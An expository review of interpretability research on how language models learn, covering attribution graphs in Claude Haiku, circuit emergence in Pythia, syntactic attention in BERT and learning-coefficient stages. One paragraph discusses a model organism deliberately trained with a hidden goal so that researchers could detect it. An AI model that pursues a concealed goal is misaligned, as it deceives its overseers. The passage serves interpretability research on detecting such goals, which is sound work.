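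Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for Dallas that promotes a group for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote another group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming groups both promote features for saying "Austin". The graph therefore contains the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut to the answer.

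Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the capital-naming features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The most telling test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and identified the California features in it. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not produce. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed much stronger activation, possibly because those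 features fit the circuit less well.

All of this evidence comes from one set of weights, so the result does not use earlier checkpoints under the removal test. The graph does not show whether the shortcut or the two-step route formed first, or whether one replaced the other during training.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as selected successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

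The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they show what information an attention head carried between positions, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head. The older weight analysis by Elhage and colleagues explains more in this case. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer to the letter of the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

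The transcoder's errors also appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. When the model refused a malware request full of scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Features may be too narrow even when reconstruction is good. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand addresses this but makes the analysis depend more on the researcher's judgement.

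A transcoder can predict the MLP outputs well and still compute them differently from the model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate transcoders for each layer had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to one early step, which is easier to read but hides the interaction. Across 20 prompts on the research model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues compared how whole layers responded to a disturbance, the local replacement model was reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate many layers later.

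### One prompt or a general mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues call their findings existence proofs. The Dallas experiments support the claim that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step in completing one sentence, but they do not establish that Haiku answers other questions about capitals this way, or that other models do.

Later work has extended the result to other models and prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using all 50 US states. Reading one graph by hand takes an experienced person about two hours, so Birardi and Paulo wrote rules that label features by their responses to a few related prompts. The rules sorted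 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight groups.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the answer for one state into the answer for another by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Using random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%, and using the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for 4.2%. The labels are therefore informative. The success rate was similar for naming the author who created a character (77.8%), but lower for naming the founder of the company behind a product (41.7%) and the first name of a painting's artist (18.9%).

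These figures are weaker evidence for the intermediate step than for the labels. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. One combination amplified only the features for the capital, which can change the answer without passing through a state. A success rate for the state features alone would test the two-step account more directly.

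Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku can plan rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

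### Where training history enters

Haiku was pretrained to predict text and then fine-tuned to behave as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues make some suggestions about what each stage contributed, but they did not use a checkpoint from pretraining.

Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversation formatting, Haiku invented an answer, "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The graph for the second prompt contains a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar people suppress this group. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the features for familiar people, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

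Both prompts ran on the same fine-tuned weights, so they show how Haiku responds to two formats, not how a pretrained model differs from a fine-tuned one. The explanation that fine-tuning taught Haiku not to guess comes from knowledge of how Anthropic trains its models, not from the graphs. To test that explanation, researchers would need to check whether the "can't answer" features and their connections were already present in the weights from before fine-tuning.

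The evidence on refusals is closer to a historical comparison. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, that feed into general features for harmful requests. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to a general refusal.

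The text used to train a dictionary affects which features it contains. Ordinary web text includes few conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, so a dictionary trained on it could miss refusal features that the model has. The 18-layer research model was not fine-tuned, but it also differs from Haiku in size and capability, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The cleanest test would train one crosscoder on activations from the same model before and after fine-tuning, using both web text and assistant conversations.

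Knowledge of the training procedure matters more in a case study of a model with a hidden goal. Ameisen and colleagues credit Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein with developing this model as a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a known trait so that researchers can study it. Ameisen and colleagues could check their graph against the goal because they knew other researchers had trained it into the model. In an ordinary model, nobody can confirm that a feature labelled as a secret goal really corresponds to one. Knowing the training procedure also supports the claim that the goal came from training, which no graph of the finished model could establish.

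Researchers can know about a planted goal from a record of the training procedure, without an earlier checkpoint. But knowing the goal may make it easier to recognise in an attribution graph, so finding it does not show that the method would reveal an unknown goal.

### Graphs at more than one checkpoint

Attribution graphs from several points in training could show whether Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin came before the two-step route. Making them would take a lot of computation because each new set of weights needs its own transcoder. The public tool for drawing graphs, presented in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), still needs a model with pre-trained transcoders, according to its PyPI listing, *circuit-tracer*.

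Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours to train on an H100 GPU. Training one for each of 154 checkpoints, the number Pythia has, would take about 32,000 hours. Researchers would also have to match features across the separately trained transcoders, as they do with autoencoders.

Using the MLP's own neurons avoids both problems. Ameisen and colleagues regard raw neurons as a workable but less interpretable substitute for transcoder features, and Arora and colleagues build their graphs from neurons. A neuron also stays in the same position in the network throughout training, even if its role changes.

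### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement across training checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter version, nine of them from PolyPythias. At each checkpoint they froze the nonlinear parts of the network, much as Ameisen and colleagues do, and used the resulting linear model to score every MLP neuron at the chosen positions. They then tested the highest-scoring neurons by intervention and used a form of path patching to find which attention heads those neurons worked with, rather than drawing a full graph of the connections.

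The task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". A model passed only if it chose correctly for both the singular and the plural version of a phrase. Up to step 512, every model passed less than 2% of the time because it always preferred the singular verb. At step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and the larger one scored 99.0%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%. The larger model's remaining errors were on phrases where the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys".

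Yao and colleagues measured a set of components in two ways. The agreement gap G is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verbs. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the components' activations are replaced with averages. Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves towards its opposite when the components receive their activations from the other version of the phrase:

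necessity = (G − G_averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_other is the gap when the model reads the other version of the phrase, still scored in favour of the original verb. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-scoring neurons at the subject that reached 50% on both measures.

After the models had learned the task, this set generally shrank until about halfway through training, though not smoothly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the set had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These counts are partly interpolated. A stable core remained throughout, with 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 still in the final set. In two of the smaller runs, the set grew sharply again at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, coinciding with sudden spikes in their loss. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified these two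 runs as outliers.

The heads that carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase also changed during training, as the name movers did in the study by Tigges and colleagues. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of this information at first. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Many neurons that had acted through a layer-15 head early in training later acted mainly through the layer-13 head. In each of the smaller models, the set of three most important heads differed between step 2,000 and the end.

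Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit from the final weights of the larger model, with ten neurons at the subject, head 7 in layer 13, and eight neurons at the end of the phrase. Averaging out these components reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76 (78% necessity), and swapping them moved it to −2.29 (83% sufficiency). A circuit with the same head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, scored only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%. The small circuit also controlled agreement in Wikipedia sentences, with scores of 73% and 82%, but failed on phrases with an added adverb.

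The ten subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but weakly and about equally to singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The finished circuit therefore seems to detect plurals and default to the singular otherwise, which fits the early preference for singular verbs. It is not the complete mechanism, since Yao and colleagues chose some of its neurons by hand and left out a weaker route through layer 15 and neurons at the preposition.

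Under the removal test, checkpoints are not needed to support the claim that this circuit carries most of the agreement signal in the finished model, but they are needed for the claims that it was once more diffuse and used different heads.

Yao and colleagues do not explain why the circuit shrank. They suggest that the early, diffuse version may serve as a scaffold for the later one, and compare the process to grokking. The comparison is loose because accuracy on test phrases did not rise late in training, as it does in grokking. It was already high at step 2,000 and later fell slightly. Retraining the smaller Pythia with different amounts of weight decay would test whether the pressure behind grokking in modular addition also shrank this circuit.

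## Two results that began from training history

Most of the results so far began with a finished network, and researchers used checkpoints later, if at all, but two studies started with checkpoints. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed one structure through the training of a language model, then trained new models in which they suppressed or promoted it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided training into stages by estimating a geometric property of the weights at each checkpoint.

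### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT is a transformer that learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The training program hides 15% of the tokens.

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which each word depends on another, called its parent. In "small birds build ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "build". Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads in a fully trained BERT specialise in one such relation, for example by linking verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

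They measured it with a probe. For a given head and word, the probe picks the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction, as the parent. For each type of relation, the researchers keep the most accurate head. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose parent these heads identify correctly. The probe has no trainable weights, so it cannot learn grammar itself.

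To measure grammatical ability separately, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Structure first, then grammar

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random seeds and analysed checkpoints up to step 300,000. In each run, the loss fell steeply over a stretch of 20,000–30,000 steps. To date the sudden changes, they looked for the point where a measure f speeds up most:

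break(f, Δ) = argmax_t {[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]}

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. If a score is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 at checkpoints Δ steps apart, then at the middle checkpoint the first bracket is 0.28 and the second is 0.02, which makes that checkpoint a strong candidate for the break.

The attachment score jumped at the start of the steep fall in loss and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three runs. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so they do not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. They also remained when the researchers measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

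This order suggests that the network needs the structure before it can learn the grammar, but both could have a common cause, as with induction heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in training.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

They added a term to the loss that depends on attention between grammatically linked words:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

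Here γ(x_i, x_j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives to the link between words i and j, and the sum covers all linked pairs. A positive λ penalises such attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
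| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Permanent suppression lowered the model's BLiMP score by 7 percentage points at step 100,000 and by 13 points at step 300,000. Promotion hardly changed the score but raised the loss by about 0.62 nats, so the model gave the hidden token only about half as much probability. Grammatical ability therefore seems to require some of this structure, but forcing the network to have more of it makes its predictions worse.

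Chen and colleagues say the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong. The suppressed models still scored well above chance, and the researchers concede that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may also have removed more than syntax, because grammatically linked words are often close together and the suppressed models paid much less attention to nearby words in general. The researchers accept that something closely associated with the structure could be responsible, but they point out that whenever they made the structure appear earlier or later in training, the rise in grammatical ability still came after it.

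In the suppressed models, the loss began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. These models seem to have learned an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words, and for a while they outperformed the ordinary ones. This suggested that the alternative strategy competes with syntactic attention, and that a network might benefit from a delay before it can use syntactic attention.

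A delay of 3,000 steps did help at first. Once the researchers lifted the penalty, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. At step 100,000 the loss was 0.02 nats lower, meaning the model gave the hidden token about 2% more probability. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so part of this small advantage may be luck. The advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

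Longer delays harmed the models. Models performed worst on every measure when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was forming. When the penalty ended even later, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened.

### What the finished models would have suggested

Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models, taken from a public collection, that differ only in random seed. The models' attachment scores did not correlate with their loss or BLiMP accuracy. Someone with only these finished models would have concluded that syntactic attention has little to do with grammatical ability.

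Earlier researchers had found that removing the specialised heads from a trained network does more damage than removing others, which suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues argue that this evidence is also weak, because a structure may be a leftover from early training, as the human tailbone is from evolution, and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes damage.

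The comparison between seeds has a simpler flaw. All 25 models went through the same training, so they probably all have the structure to a similar degree. The small differences between them are weak evidence of what would happen to a model without it. The penalty created models that lack the structure, so it could reveal an effect that the comparison missed.

Under the removal test, earlier checkpoints are essential to the claim that the structure appears before the grammatical ability. They only corroborate the claim that the ability depends on the structure. The decisive evidence for that claim is the final scores of models retrained with the structure suppressed, which support it on their own. However, the researchers learned from the checkpoints that there was a particular period in which to intervene.

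### The local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues had to know which structure to follow. Hoogland and colleagues looked for a measure that would detect important changes without this knowledge, and took one from singular learning theory. This theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same output.

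A solution is degenerate if the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this by volume. Take all the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ. If λ is large, good weights quickly become rare as ε shrinks, so the solution needs precise weights. If λ is small, many different weights do almost equally well.

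For a network with a single weight w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions add up, so λ is 1 for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴. The losses 100w² and w² have the same λ, so λ does not measure how steep the valley is. It behaves more like half the number of weights that matter, with weights that matter only slightly counting for less.

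Nobody can calculate this volume for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, the sampler takes noisy training steps that keep it near w*. It tends to visit weights w with a probability proportional to:

exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here ℓ is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ sets how strongly it returns to w*. The estimate compares the average loss of the samples with the loss at the start:

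λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

If the solution is degenerate, the loss rises little because the noise mostly moves the weights in directions that don't affect it. The one-weight examples confirm this. If we ignore the pull of γ, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct coefficients, ½ and ¼.

### Stages of training

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect stages. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data, the preferred solution is the one with the smallest value of approximately:

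F = nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples. With few examples the learner may prefer a simple solution with a higher loss, and with more examples it switches to a more complex solution that fits better. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower and a coefficient 10 higher. The switch comes when 0.01n = 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. Neural networks do not train this way, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. They expected changes in a network to appear as rises and falls in λ̂, with plateaus between them.

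Their language model is a transformer with two layers, no MLPs and about 3 million weights, trained on part of the Pile. They estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, which took about 200 GPU hours, smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary at each plateau. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages:

| Stage | Steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
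| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It begins to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | None found |

Four more runs with different seeds went through the same first four stages, but in three of the five runs the last stage split further. The final weights would show the induction circuit but not the simpler strategies the model used before it. They also wouldn't show that the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together during LM2, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

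The coefficient can also fall. It fell during LM3, which Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain, and for a long stretch in a second, smaller transformer that they trained to solve regression problems from examples in its input. During that stretch, many of the weights in the smaller model's normalisation layers shrank to zero, and it became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Standard measures of curvature missed three of that model's four stage boundaries.

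### How much the coefficient found alone

The procedure that places the boundaries uses no information about heads or behaviour. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues could define the restricted and excluded loss in the modular addition study only after they had worked out the finished network's algorithm. Hoogland and colleagues list the choices in the procedure that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure time in steps or on a logarithmic scale, and how flat a plateau must be.

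The labels in the table depend on earlier work. Hoogland and colleagues chose their architecture to allow comparison with earlier studies of induction heads, and used measures from those studies to detect previous-token heads, induction heads and in-context learning. The coefficient showed when something had changed, but they needed existing knowledge to identify the change. Stages where existing measures showed nothing, such as LM5, have no interpretation.

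The match is also looser than it appears in the table. The score for previous-token heads rises throughout LM3 and LM4, so the boundary between those stages does not separate two distinct events. Many properties of a network change during training, and some would coincide with boundaries drawn almost anywhere. Drawing boundaries at random and counting the matches would show how much agreement to expect by chance. A stronger test would be to use the coefficient to identify a stage in a model nobody has studied, then see whether researchers can find a previously unknown structure that formed during it.

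Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of whether degeneracy causes development to future work. They claimed in the title of their preprint that degeneracy "drives" development, but removed that word from the title of the version published in 2025.

### From many checkpoints to one

Estimating λ requires only one set of weights, so the same tools can also describe a single checkpoint. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) narrows the measurement to one component, such as an attention head, and to any chosen kind of text. The study still followed the refined coefficients through training and found that the curves for different heads in the two-layer model start out similar and then separate by head type.

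Susceptibilities go further towards the single checkpoint. *Structural Inference* (2025) calculated them for individual tokens at step 49,900 of the same model's 50,000. A susceptibility measures how a component of the network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example. To estimate it for attention head C and a token y in context x, the sampler changes only the weights of that head. For each sample it records φ_C, the rise in the overall loss, and ℓ_xy, the loss on that token. The susceptibility is the covariance of these quantities with the sign reversed:

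χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where L is the overall loss. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. A standard result from physics connects such fluctuations to the way a system responds to a small push, so the researchers can predict the effect of a change in the data without retraining. A method that began as a way to divide up training history can thus yield a prediction about training from one set of weights.

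### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested such predictions by running the calculation backwards. They work at Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland also works. If χ is a table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the data and dμ the resulting change in the network's components, then:

dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a table that is not square. A researcher chooses the internal change dμ, and the second equation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

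Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the two-layer model. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the model's heads. Earlier work had found that the second most important pattern in these susceptibilities separates tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. Wang and Murfet trained new models in which the tokens most strongly associated with induction counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual towards the loss, with four seeds for each setting.

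With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with ordinary training usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing these tokens also changed the model's susceptibilities to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly precise.

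This experiment shows that the susceptibilities picked out relevant data, but it is an easy test. Anyone who knows how induction heads work would expect them not to form if the model never learns from repeated sequences, so a researcher could probably have chosen the tokens by hand.

A second experiment is more informative because it was less obvious which data to use. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data omit strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so a network can get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which method it learned.

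The theory predicts that when two solutions have equal loss, training favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. Strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))", should make the nesting solution more complex and so favour counting. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but too many closing ones early in the string, should favour nesting.

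They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where checking nesting gives a score close to 1 and counting gives a score close to 0. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the extra examples meant to favour counting, and all 100 networks learned to count. With the examples meant to favour nesting, it rose to 0.497.

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but only the first happened for the predicted reason. The examples meant to favour nesting should have raised the coefficient of the counting solutions, but they lowered the coefficient of every solution, and lowered it much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which describes very small changes. The result supports using susceptibilities to find influential data, but weakens the claim that the theory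 explains how those data have their effect.

Most of these findings don't depend much on checkpoints. The circuit's absence and the choice between nesting and counting are visible in the finished networks, although showing that a circuit formed earlier requires a record of training. The main limits are that the language model has only 3 million weights and that, as Wang and Murfet acknowledge, estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation.

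### How reliable the estimates are

The estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and several papers that use or try to improve them report problems. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated λ repeatedly for the same trained model, changing only the sampler. The estimate varied systematically with γ, the strength of the pull back to the starting weights. The paper describes this as consistent with the theory, because a weaker pull lets the sampler explore a larger volume. Still, a coefficient has little meaning unless researchers also report the settings that produced it.

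Tuning the settings does not fully solve the problem. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) finds that trying many settings can identify a stable working point but can't certify that the sampler has converged, and it recommends repeating the measurement at several distances from the trained weights. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler to keep it numerically stable, and the step size varied by a factor of 300 between experiments. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler may give plausible but inaccurate results without any obvious sign of failure. Susceptibilities have the same weakness, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) leaves the robustness of its settings to future work.

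The theory also defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Lau and colleagues, who devised the estimator, showed that it recovers the right coefficient for trained networks. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates at earlier checkpoints too, when γ was large enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

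These problems affect the stages more than the patterning experiments. Attention patterns and test accuracy show whether the new networks in the patterning experiments changed as intended, independently of the estimates. The stage boundaries have no such check. They depend on the shape of the curve rather than its height, so they would stay the same if a different γ multiplied every estimate by the same factor. But if γ affects early and late checkpoints differently, the plateaus could move and the number of stages could change. Dividing the same training run into stages at several values of γ would show which of the five stages are robust.

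## Whether interpretability needs training history

Estimating a coefficient at hundreds of checkpoints is worthwhile only if researchers need what they learn from training history. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argued in 2023 that people who examine only finished networks can easily mistake an appealing story for an explanation. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, thinks the field's central task is to understand a single finished network. Each accepts many of the other's points, and much of their disagreement is about which questions interpretability should answer.

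### Saphra's argument from evolution

In her Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore its development. She makes her case with the example of cuckoos. Europeans once thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest welcomed the chance to show Christian hospitality. After Darwin's work on brood parasites, the bird seemed instead to have been tricked. Its behaviour is hard to interpret correctly without the history of the two species.

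A structure in a finished network may not do what it appears to do. It may have lost its original function, or mattered only as a step towards a later structure. It may also be a side effect of training that never had a function, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. Any of these histories could leave an attention head with a clear grammatical pattern.

In her view, interventions on the finished network don't fully settle the matter. Researchers can often make only slight changes to a few units, so they may miss how features interact. The altered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, which could make the network behave erratically even if the altered part wasn't central to its strategy. In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may matter for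 French in particular, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it damages many abilities at once.

Evidence from training can help choose between two explanations of the same pattern. Researchers have claimed that words closely linked in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar representations in a language model, which suggests that the model groups words by grammar. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" are grammatical neighbours that also often occur together, while "uncle" and "football" are not neighbours and don't often occur together. The similarities in the finished model could therefore reflect either grammar or how often words occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible because models encode local information first, and learn longer dependencies more easily when they can build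 them from short, familiar phrases.

### Why the text classifiers formed clusters

In her most detailed example, she and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into distinct clusters. They could use a model's connections to other models on the loss surface to predict how it would generalise.

The usual test of such a connection is to mix the weights of two networks, A and B, in varying proportions and measure the loss along the way:

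w(α) = (1 − α) w_A + α w_B

barrier = max_α { L(w(α)) − [(1 − α) L(w_A) + α L(w_B)] }

If both networks have a loss of 0.3 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.6. If the loss stays near 0.3 for every mixture, the barrier is close to zero and the networks are connected.

Saphra and her co-authors suspected that the runs had become trapped in different basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. But the cluster that generalised worse could also have been an earlier stage of training that the slower runs would eventually have left. The team examined several checkpoints and found that the models at the centre of each cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of their cluster as training went on, so these runs did seem trapped. Some other models moved to the better cluster, so slowness accounted for part of the pattern too.

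Checkpoints were essential to the claim that runs become trapped, but not to finding the clusters or predicting how their members would generalise, and Saphra doesn't claim they were. She accepts that a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when some property is present. She writes that even ancient people could see that eyes see and hearts pump blood, though her joking addition that "brains are refrigerators" shows that a seemingly obvious function can be wrong. She also accepts that observing training is not enough to establish a cause. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics, and claims about training may need experiments too.

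### Explaining a process instead of a model

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, extends the argument to AI research in general. It borrows the film industry's phrase "fix it in post", which means leaving problems during filming for the editors to repair. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the model remained.

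The paper centres on the difference between asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input and asking why it developed that behaviour. An answer to the first question applies to one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces. Biderman and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers therefore often describe the wrong thing. If the neurons in a circuit change from one checkpoint or run to another, then a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accidental feature of one network.

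Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and design a procedure that reliably produces what they want. Developers can already predict a model's overall loss from its size and computing budget. Predictions of particular behaviours are rarer, but memorisation is one example. The original Pythia experiments tested the prediction that models memorise later passages more readily, and found that a passage's place in the training order had no effect. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. They add that prediction alone is not understanding, since someone could fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it.

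The best example for the view that interpretability needs training history is selective neurons, which respond strongly to only one class of input, such as pictures of cats. Researchers improved image classifiers' performance by discouraging these neurons during training, even though a finished network appears to need them. Other researchers later found that the neurons were left over from an early stage of training.

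The retraining experiment needed no checkpoints to show that a network can do better without selective neurons. Only the claim that these neurons are left over from early training needs checkpoints. Ablating the neurons in the finished network might also have shown that it did not depend on them, so this example is mainly evidence against inferring a neuron's importance from what it responds to.

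### Two meanings of developmental interpretability

Hoogland and others proposed developmental interpretability in 2023, a few months after Saphra's essay, and acknowledged that she had suggested much the same. Their two main motivating examples were the formation of induction heads and a study of superposition in toy models, which are very small networks. Both seemed to connect sudden changes in a network with its internal structure.

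The programme therefore concentrated on phase changes. Its founders argued that phase changes are easy to find, because some measurable quantity changes sharply, and likely to recur across networks. Mice similarly differ from one another but share the same anatomy, which lets biologists generalise. The founders' working hypothesis was that enough of what a network learns, though not necessarily all of it, arises in phase changes that researchers could organise the study of the rest around them.

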